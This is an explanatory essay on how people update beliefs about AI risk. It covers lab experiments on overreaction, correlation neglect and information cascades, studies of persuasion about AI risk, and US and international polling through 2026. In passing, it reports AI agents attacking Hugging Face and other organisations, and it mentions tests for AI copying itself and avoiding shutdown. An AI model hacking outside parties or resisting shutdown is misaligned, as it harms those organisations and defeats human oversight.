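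People revise their beliefs more easily when they are less sure of them. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed students a grid of 100 black and white squares, which set the prior probability that a randomly chosen square was white. Students sometimes saw the grid for a quarter of a second and sometimes had up to 30 seconds to count. They then received a hint about the square that was 60% or 80% reliable. After the brief view, they were less sure of their prior and gave the hint more weight, although under Bayes' rule this kind of uncertainty shouldn't affect the average answer. Everyone did the quick version first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that most people's beliefs about AI risk would change easily, because they have nothing as precise as a count to base them on.

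### Diagnostic expectations

Ask people what share of the Irish have red hair and they tend to guess too high. Red hair is rare in Ireland, but it is much more common there than elsewhere, so it comes to mind. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer built a theory of forecasting on this habit in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2018). In their model, people overweight whatever the latest news has made more likely than it was before. For a yes-or-no question, the rule becomes

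perceived odds = correct odds × (likelihood ratio of the latest news)^θ

where θ measures the distortion and is zero for a Bayesian.

In the earlier example, a woman's estimate should rise from 10% to 25% when news of an escaped agent triples her odds. With θ = 0.5, a moderate distortion, it rises to 37%. If nothing relevant happens the following month, the latest news has a likelihood ratio of 1, the distortion disappears, and her estimate falls back to 25%. This 12-point drop without news is a swing in the strict sense, although most of her original rise was justified.

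The formula from the card experiments, however, puts the same woman's estimate at only 22%, because a threefold signal is above the switching point. The two accounts make similar predictions for weak news but different ones for strong news. The evidence for the formula comes largely from inference tasks, while the evidence for diagnostic expectations comes largely from forecasting tasks. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes one model for both kinds of task, in which people misjudge a signal because they pay limited attention to the features that determine its strength. Neglecting one feature produces the pattern from the card experiments, but neglecting several can produce a different one.

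### Counting one source several times

People often treat reports that share a source as separate evidence, which economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by asking people to estimate a hidden number. Four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining the first computer's estimate with one other computer's. The experimenters explained this, so participants could recover the four original estimates with simple arithmetic.

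Suppose the first computer gives 1,400 and the other three give 1,000. Ignoring any prior information about the number, the best estimate is the average, 1,100. But someone in the second group sees 1,400, 1,200, 1,200 and 1,200. If she averages those, she gets 1,250, which gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

Many participants did roughly this, while others corrected for the overlap almost completely, so average beliefs moved too far whenever the first computer's estimate was far off. Most of those who went wrong could do the arithmetic but hadn't thought to look for the original estimates. When the experimenters drew attention to those estimates, beliefs became much more accurate.

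The mistake in this experiment is like counting three articles about one escaped agent as three escapes. It is unusually easy to correct here, because participants are told exactly how the reports overlap. A newspaper reader would have to work out for herself that two stories both rest on one company's blog post, though she may recognise a repeated story more readily than a repeated number.

### Information cascades

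People also learn from others' conclusions, which can lead them to ignore their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory of information cascades in 1992. In a cascade, each person sensibly follows the people before her regardless of her own evidence, so those after her learn nothing new from her choice.

In the example below, a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Seven people each receive a private signal that is right two times in three, and each announces a view in turn. They hear earlier announcements but not the signals behind them. A "dangerous" signal doubles the odds of danger and a "safe" signal halves them.

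| Person | Private signal | Odds of danger from public information | Odds after own signal | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 2 | Dangerous | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 3 | Safe | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 4 | Safe | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Dangerous |
| *A public test, right three times in four, finds the technology safe* | | *4 to 3* | | |
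| 5 | Safe | 4 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Safe |
| 6 | Safe | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | Safe |
| 7 | Dangerous | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Safe |

The cascade starts with the third person. Her own signal is "safe", but the two earlier announcements of "dangerous" outweigh it. The fourth person knows that she would have said "dangerous" either way, so he learns nothing from her and also says "dangerous" whatever his own signal is. If a thousand more people followed, their unanimous opinion would still rest on the first two signals. When the technology is safe, those two signals will both be wrong one time in nine.

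The consensus rests on so little evidence that one moderately reliable public test is enough to break it. The fifth and sixth people's own signals matter again, and by the seventh person a cascade has begun in the opposite direction. Opinion has gone from unanimous alarm to unanimous reassurance, although the technology has not changed. Some movement was justified because the public test was real evidence, but opinion could reverse this completely only because the first four announcements had hidden an even split of signals.

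Anderson and Holt ran almost exactly this game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each participant privately drew a ball from one of two urns, then publicly guessed which urn it was. Two-thirds of the balls in each urn matched its label. Cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where the order of draws made them possible, and in some of these, participants settled on the wrong urn.

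Later work found that people copy others less than they should in theory. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* When the evidence favoured following others over their own signal, participants stuck with their signal more often than not. The average player gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. This stubbornness costs the player money but helps later players, because her choice still reveals her signal. In longer games, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) found that cascades usually collapsed soon after they formed and then formed again, often on the correct answer.

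Cascades also depend on people seeing only others' choices, not the evidence behind them. If the first two people had published their evidence or their exact probabilities, the others could have combined that with their own information. So cascades are a better model of public statements, which people either sign or don't, than of technical arguments, where a reader can inspect the reasons. They are probably also a better model of a politician who notices that colleagues have become worried than of a researcher who has run her own tests.

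### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how repetition and social pressure can spread belief in a danger. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a claim about a danger gets attention, more people can recall it, so it seems more plausible. They then repeat it, which makes it easier for others to recall. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant, which makes agreement look wider than it is.

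Their cases include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump, where they argue that fear far exceeded the evidence of harm. They give a large role to campaigners, whom they call availability entrepreneurs, but accept that campaigns can do good by drawing attention to neglected dangers. Social pressure could also keep people quiet about a real danger if worrying about it looked foolish.

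One part of the availability cascade mechanism, that repetition makes a claim seem truer, has good experimental support. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements that appeared in every session but not for new ones, though the students had learned nothing between sessions about whether the repeated statements were true. The evidence for cascades as a whole is historical, and historical cases can't show what people would have believed without the repetition.

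An audience that overreacts also gives others a reason to alarm it. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that someone who knows how a person overreacts can design a bet that she will accept, with no limit on her expected loss. Someone who only underreacts can't be exploited this way. The proof concerns an idealised bet, but firms that sell protection against rogue AI and politicians who campaign on the subject have a milder version of the same incentive.

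### From cards to AI news

The right answer in the card task can be calculated, but nobody knows how much a real AI incident should change anyone's mind. Suppose a man raised his estimate of the chance of disaster from 10% to 15% after hearing that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the attack was only 1.2 times as likely in a world headed for disaster as in one that wasn't, he should have stopped at 12%, so he overreacted. If it was five times as likely, he should have gone to 36%, so he underreacted. Predicting the direction of his error from the experiments requires knowing this likelihood ratio, and people who disagree about AI risk disagree about what it is.

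One treatment in the card experiments used signals of uncertain strength. Participants learned that the card's reliability was equally likely to be either of two values, typically one near 50% and one near 80%. The correct answer was 65.6%, but on average they gave about 61% or 62%, which is an underreaction. Reading about an AI incident is closer to this treatment than to those with signals of known strength.

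Augenblick and colleagues also expect underreaction when people can't tell which way a signal points, as is often the case with AI news. A company that discloses a rogue agent reveals a danger, but also shows that its monitoring caught the problem. A reader who can't decide which matters more may not change her mind at all. The theory applies only to people who pay attention, and many never see the story.

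These findings make it plausible that concern is sometimes too steady. Based on the table, someone who put the risk at 10% and then received nearly conclusive evidence of danger would raise her estimate to only 46%, when she should have raised it to 69%. She would be less concerned than the evidence warranted, even though she would seem alarmed compared with her neighbours.

A run of incidents can produce the same error even if none is strong evidence alone. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* starts from the observation that people underestimate how strongly two weak signals together support a rare event. If an event has a 1% chance and each of two independent signals is ten times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, one signal raises the chance to only 9%, but both raise it to 50%. Someone who roughly averages the two signals stays near 9%.

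Correlation neglect is the opposite mistake, in which people treat copies as independent evidence. Which mistake is the greater danger depends on where the signals came from. Someone who counted Meta's and Anthropic's overlapping disclosures as two separate warnings would be neglecting correlation. But OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came from a different test at a different company, so someone who dismissed it as a repeat of the same warning would be making the mistake Piccione and Rubinstein describe.

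## Experiments on changing people's minds about AI risk

The danger from AI can change over a year, but it barely changes during an hour-long experiment. If people give a higher estimate after a talk than before it, or if two groups who read different articles on the same day give different answers, a change in the danger can't explain the difference. Unlike the card experiments, these studies have no correct answer to compare estimates with, so they can measure how far opinions move but not how far they should move.

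### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He then talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that chatbots learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

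Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how the event affected the audience's opinions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered afterwards. The answers of 89 people could be matched across the two. The main question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

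The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but 20 points was the smallest rise it could show, because these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer. Under Bayes' rule, someone at 50% should move to 57% after hearing something she judges to be about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. To move to 70%, she would need a ratio of 2.3.

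People who had heard less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

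The fall among experts came from two people, so it is weak evidence that experts found the talk unconvincing. The broader pattern is better supported, although people rated their own familiarity, and only after the event.

The audience wasn't typical, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the matched answers exaggerate its effect. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the study. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't say how much answers would have changed if people had just thought about the question for an hour. They also report no later survey of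 the same people.

### Headlines and short readings

Randomized experiments deal with several of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

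The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Each increase is about what would result if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest didn't move. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Someone can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking it will, so none of these figures is a probability of disaster.

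Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction, but the third experiment found no such effect. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments did not test institutions. Readers can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a regulator who spends more on one may have less for the other.

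*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues on the opposing side. They argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A survey experiment on individual readers can't settle whether this happens.

Experts moved even less than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, 87 of whom continued past a short reading partway through the survey. The survey randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: a summary of the problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Before and after the reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic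 risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Field suggests that the experts held settled worldviews that a short text couldn't shift. That may be true, but with only about 22 people per text, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on Hoes and Gilardi's readers. Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. But the less worried experts could equally know less because they have less reason to read about the research.

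A message can also change what someone believes without making them want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician, so they showed 1,063 Americans messages in sets of four and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages, so it can't show whether any changed a belief. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for regulation, argue that a message as stark as the title of Soares's book may make people defensive. None of the 15 people at the Harvard talk who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimate, but people who would get defensive about extinction probably wouldn't attend a talk about it.

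### How long the effects last

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Field reports surveying people again weeks later. General studies of persuasion have done this, and they suggest that much of the immediate effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for longer. Between 5 and 10 months after a conversation with an AI, 14% of the effect on their attitudes remained, while any remaining effect of human persuaders was too small to detect.

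If the Harvard newcomers' 12-point rise faded at the same rates, about 5 points would remain after a month and fewer than 2 after ten months. This estimate is rough because people may remember an evening with an author better than a conversation with a chatbot, and those who keep reading about AI will see the arguments again. But if a talk's effect fades like this, a burst of publicity could raise public concern for a few months before it returned almost to where it began, without any new evidence about the risk.

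### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, carried out a much more demanding experiment in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

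The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the pair had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists.

By the end, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. It is doubtful that the sceptics' views changed at all, because their average estimate fell slightly while their median rose. The definition of catastrophe was narrower than at Harvard, covering extinction or a near-total and permanent collapse but not a loss of power to AI.

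The sceptics' arguments also did little to lower the worried group's estimates. Six of its members lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Such a change makes sense if public concern leads to better safety rules.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Their forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The sceptics' median probability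 of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%.

The institute also asked participants what evidence would change their minds by 2030. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and its absence would reassure the worried group, but participants' forecasts implied that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant. Apart from this question, sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

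Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how informative the better questions were. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks the answer to some question has a 20% chance of being yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 1%, her current estimate. They should, because if she expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

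Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have found new evidence, but an information cascade can start this way if they are all watching each other.

These exchanges took place before AI agents could do much useful work, so they show what informed people thought in 2023. The institute had recruited the sceptics from its 2022 tournament, and has since checked 38 of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. This gives no clear reason to trust either side's estimate for 2100. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 don't by themselves meet the METR condition, but they are closer to the demonstrations the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023. A sceptic who became more worried that summer may have been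 responding to the kind of evidence he had said would change his mind.

### A good argument or a weak opinion

The Harvard newcomers may have changed their estimates because they heard a good argument for the first time. That would explain why the people who knew the subject best, and had probably heard the argument before, hardly changed theirs. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really changed their minds.

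But newcomers would also move most if their opinions were weak to begin with. One of the answers on the survey was "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for someone with no idea. In the laboratory, people who were less sure of their starting estimate gave more weight to a hint, and a fluent speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right.

The starting estimates give some support to the second explanation. Before the event, newcomers gave similar estimates to people who knew the subject well, but they ended up more worried than the people who knew most. If they had been catching up on arguments that the others already knew, one might expect them to end up about as worried as the others. Perhaps they had learned the arguments for alarm but not yet the replies to them. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small and people with different levels of knowledge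 may have come for different reasons.

Comparison with the institute's project can't settle the matter. Its participants barely changed their minds, but the institute had picked them because they disagreed strongly and could defend their views. They would probably have been hard to persuade even with excellent arguments.

If the newcomers still gave estimates about 12 points higher in a follow-up survey six months later, and could explain why and answer the main objections, that would suggest they had learned something. If their estimates had mostly fallen back without any reassuring news, weak opinions would be the better explanation. By September 2026, six months after the talk, several companies had admitted that their models had hacked outside organisations, so a survey then would have needed a comparison group of similar people who had missed the talk.

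Even a lasting change of opinion could come from a bad argument, since people can remember bad arguments and forget good ones. A better experiment would have everyone hear Soares and an equally able sceptic, a month apart and in random order. If people were weighing the arguments, the two groups should give similar estimates after the second talk, since both would have heard the same arguments. If their opinions were weak, each group would lean towards the speaker it had heard last.

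## What repeated surveys of the public show

Measuring whether public opinion in a country has changed requires asking similar samples of people the same question several times, and few pollsters have done so for AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, listed a lack of good tracking studies among the field's main gaps, although their database held about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that most surveys capture a single moment.

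### One question, six times

Pew has asked American adults six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel (full series in Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
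| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. It has kept the wording the same since December 2022, so a change of wording can't explain the 14-point rise by the following summer. Sampling error can't explain it either. The margin of error for a change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so even if both polls had margins as wide as 3 points, the margin for the change would be only 4.2 points.

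Nothing after 2023 passes the same test. Mahoning Matters, a news site, gives the margin for June 2025 as 1.6 points, and Pew gives 1.8 for June 2026. The margin for the change between them is therefore

√(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points

and concern rose by only 2. The fall from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 would count only if the 2023 survey had a margin below 1.2 points, and even Pew's very large survey of November 2026 had one of 1.4. Still, a change too small to detect isn't proof that nothing changed. The 2025 and 2026 figures are compatible with no change at all and also with a real rise of 4 points.

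The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The latest interviews ended 23 days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the flat trend doesn't show how people reacted to that summer's incidents.

### The step of 2023

ChatGPT had been public for 18 days when Pew finished its December 2022 survey. By the next survey, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and the public warnings of spring 2023 had appeared. Some of this was new evidence, because tens of millions of people could try a chatbot themselves and see that it wrote better than they had thought a computer could. Much of the rest was publicity for old arguments, which some people were hearing for the first time.

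Because one survey came before all these events and one came after, any of them could explain the whole 14-point rise. Monthly surveys would have helped narrow down the cause. If concern had already reached 50% in February, the chatbot would be the most likely cause, whereas a jump in May or June would point to the warnings.

The rise in concern lasted three years, which is evidence that it was more than a scare. In the persuasion studies described above, by contrast, more than half of the effect faded within a month. People may have learned something lasting in 2023, or the warnings may never have stopped long enough for concern to fall.

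Yearly surveys can also miss a swing in concern. In the worked example earlier, only a tenth of a disturbance remained after a year. Concern could have climbed to 60% in the winter of 2023 and faded by the following August, and Pew would still have recorded 52% and then 51%. Its series is good evidence against a lasting change in the national average since 2023, but it provides little evidence about scares that lasted a few months.

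### Young and old, left and right

The average stayed flat because large increases in concern in some groups offset large decreases in others. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI. The age figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and the party figures from its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

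| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 49% | 56% |

Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 24 points since 2021, mostly in two bursts. Subgroups have wider margins of error than the full sample. If 500 people in each survey were under 30, the margin of error for a change between surveys would be about 6 points. The 3-point dip from 42% to 39% could then easily be chance, but the 16-point rise from 39% to 55% could not.

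Some young adults must have changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, because new people entering the under-30 group can't explain the rise in concern. About a sixth of the under-30s of 2026 were too young for the 2024 survey. Even if all of them were more concerned than excited, and the share among the rest had stayed at 39%, the total would have reached only 49%.

Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026. This drop has received less attention than the rise among young people, but the two nearly cancel out in the national figure.

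Since 2023, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

Members of both parties have access to the same evidence about AI, including incident reports, so evidence alone probably didn't push their concern in opposite directions. One likely cause is party cues, meaning that people adopt the views of politicians they trust. Trump, who won the presidency in November 2024, has backed fast development and called warnings about AI a "hoax". Concern among Democrats was 46% in both surveys before that election and 51% in the first one after it. The timing fits Republicans less well, because their concern had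 already fallen 4 points by August 2024.

Other questions show a similar realignment. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties have switched places on confidence in the American government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but only a third trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the European Union, though probably few people in either party had studied European AI law.

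People may also have reached these views through their own reasoning rather than by following their party. The danger of AI depends partly on what governments do, so a Democrat who expects Trump to leave AI companies alone has a reason to worry more, and a Republican who trusts him has a reason to worry less. Pew's surveys can't separate this reasoning from party cues, and both probably contribute. In either case, who holds power has influenced the answers without any new test result or incident.

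Repeated surveys are a better way to track opinion than asking people whether they have changed their minds. According to The Washington Times (2026), 35% of Democrats in an Axios Harris poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. Pew recorded a 5-point rise in Democrats' concern between June 2025 and June 2026. Both could be right if many other Democrats had become more negative about AI, but nobody could tell the direction of the overall change from the 35% alone.

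### Other countries

The large shift in American opinion may have come earlier than in other countries. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries and describes American views as relatively stable over the past year. In the same period, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia.

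The five rises are unlikely all to be flukes. Even if Pew had compared all 37 countries, the usual 5% threshold would produce only about two false alarms on average. Swedes and Americans also read about the same few AI companies, so a shared reaction to global news would not easily explain why Sweden moved by 9 points while America barely moved. Swedes might be catching up with the American rise in 2023, or reacting to something in Sweden.

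People who have heard more about AI aren't always more worried about it. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. In the United States, Gazzetta reports that 46% of people in the Chapman University survey of fears who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. These differences don't show that familiarity reduces concern, because people who already like AI may be more inclined to use it and read about it. Concern has also risen fastest among young Americans, who use chatbots heavily.

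### Measures that moved

Concern also rose in several other American survey series well before the incidents of July 2026. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), "more harm" rose from 44% to 55% and "more good" fell from 38% to 34%. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so part of the rise came from people making up their minds. Among those with an opinion, "more harm" rose from 54% to 62%.

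Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, called the change "an 11% increase", but it was a rise of 11 percentage points, or 25%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

Of these polls, Gallup's series with Bentley University comes closest to showing a swing. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that 40% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. The share had fallen to 31% by 2025 and was back up to 39% in May 2026. Pew's measure of concern barely moved in those years. Both results can be true, since a person can decide that AI does less harm than she feared and still be more nervous than excited about it. But a researcher who had only Gallup's series would conclude that Americans had calmed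 down and then become alarmed again, a pattern that doesn't appear in Pew's.

The earlier models predict a fall and recovery of this size when people overreact to noisy news. But sensible people might also have changed their views this way if the fears of 2023 hadn't come true by 2025 and AI then improved enough to threaten their jobs. Under-30s didn't follow the national pattern. Their share went from 30% in 2023 to 27%, 36% and then 47%, so the fall in concern was mostly among older people.

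Much of the new worry was about jobs. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026 in Quinnipiac's, and from 73% to 79% over the past year in Gallup's. Much of this increase may have happened before coding agents became popular in the winter of 2025–26. YouGov (2026) reported in February that 63% expected fewer jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. If YouGov and Quinnipiac are both right, most of Quinnipiac's rise came either before September or in the few weeks after YouGov's February poll.

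The next table compares changes in five series with their sampling error. Except for Pew, the last column assumes that both polls in a pair had the same margin of error. Gallup's margin is an estimate based on its 2026 sample of 3,270 people, with a fifth added because weighting a sample to match the population makes results less precise. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

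| Series | Earlier | Later | Change | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 | 2.4 |
| Fox News, extremely or very worried | 56% (two years earlier) | 63% (December 2025) | +7 | 4.2 |
| Quinnipiac, more harm than good | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 | 4.7 |
| Gallup, more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 | about 3 |
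| Reuters/Ipsos, negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 | 4.2 |

### After the summer's incidents

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September, two days after the last of these Reuters/Ipsos polls closed. The 39% was the highest since Ipsos began asking the question in March, but the poll had only 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. Even if nobody had changed their mind since August, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

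That the latest result is a record is weak evidence that concern rose. If Ipsos asked the question once a month from March to September and opinion never changed, the last of the seven results would be the highest about one time in seven. The poll was too small to tell whether concern changed. To detect a real 3-point rise four times out of five, Ipsos would need random samples of about 4,000 people each time.

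Answers to other repeated questions suggest that the incidents changed opinions less than one might expect. In late September, after most of the summer's incidents had come to light, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that this was roughly the same as in August 2025.

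YouGov, however, reported in the second half of September that concerns were "rising quickly". In its poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's question about how serious the risks are may be more sensitive than one about whether a catastrophe could happen. A voter who thought in 2025 that AI had a 2% chance of destroying humanity, and now thinks the chance is 20%, could answer "yes, it could" to the catastrophe question both times.

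Inattention doesn't fully explain the steady answers, since 69% of respondents told Ipsos in September that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Perhaps the incidents surprised the public less than they surprised AI companies, because people who had long assumed that AI would get out of control had little reason to change their minds. People may also have underreacted to strong evidence, as participants did in the card experiments.

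### How to make a false trend

Many polls from autumn 2026 asked a question only once or used new wording. Their results show what people thought at the time, but comparing them over time can be misleading. For example, in a January 2026 Fox News poll, 59% of voters said AI was developing too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

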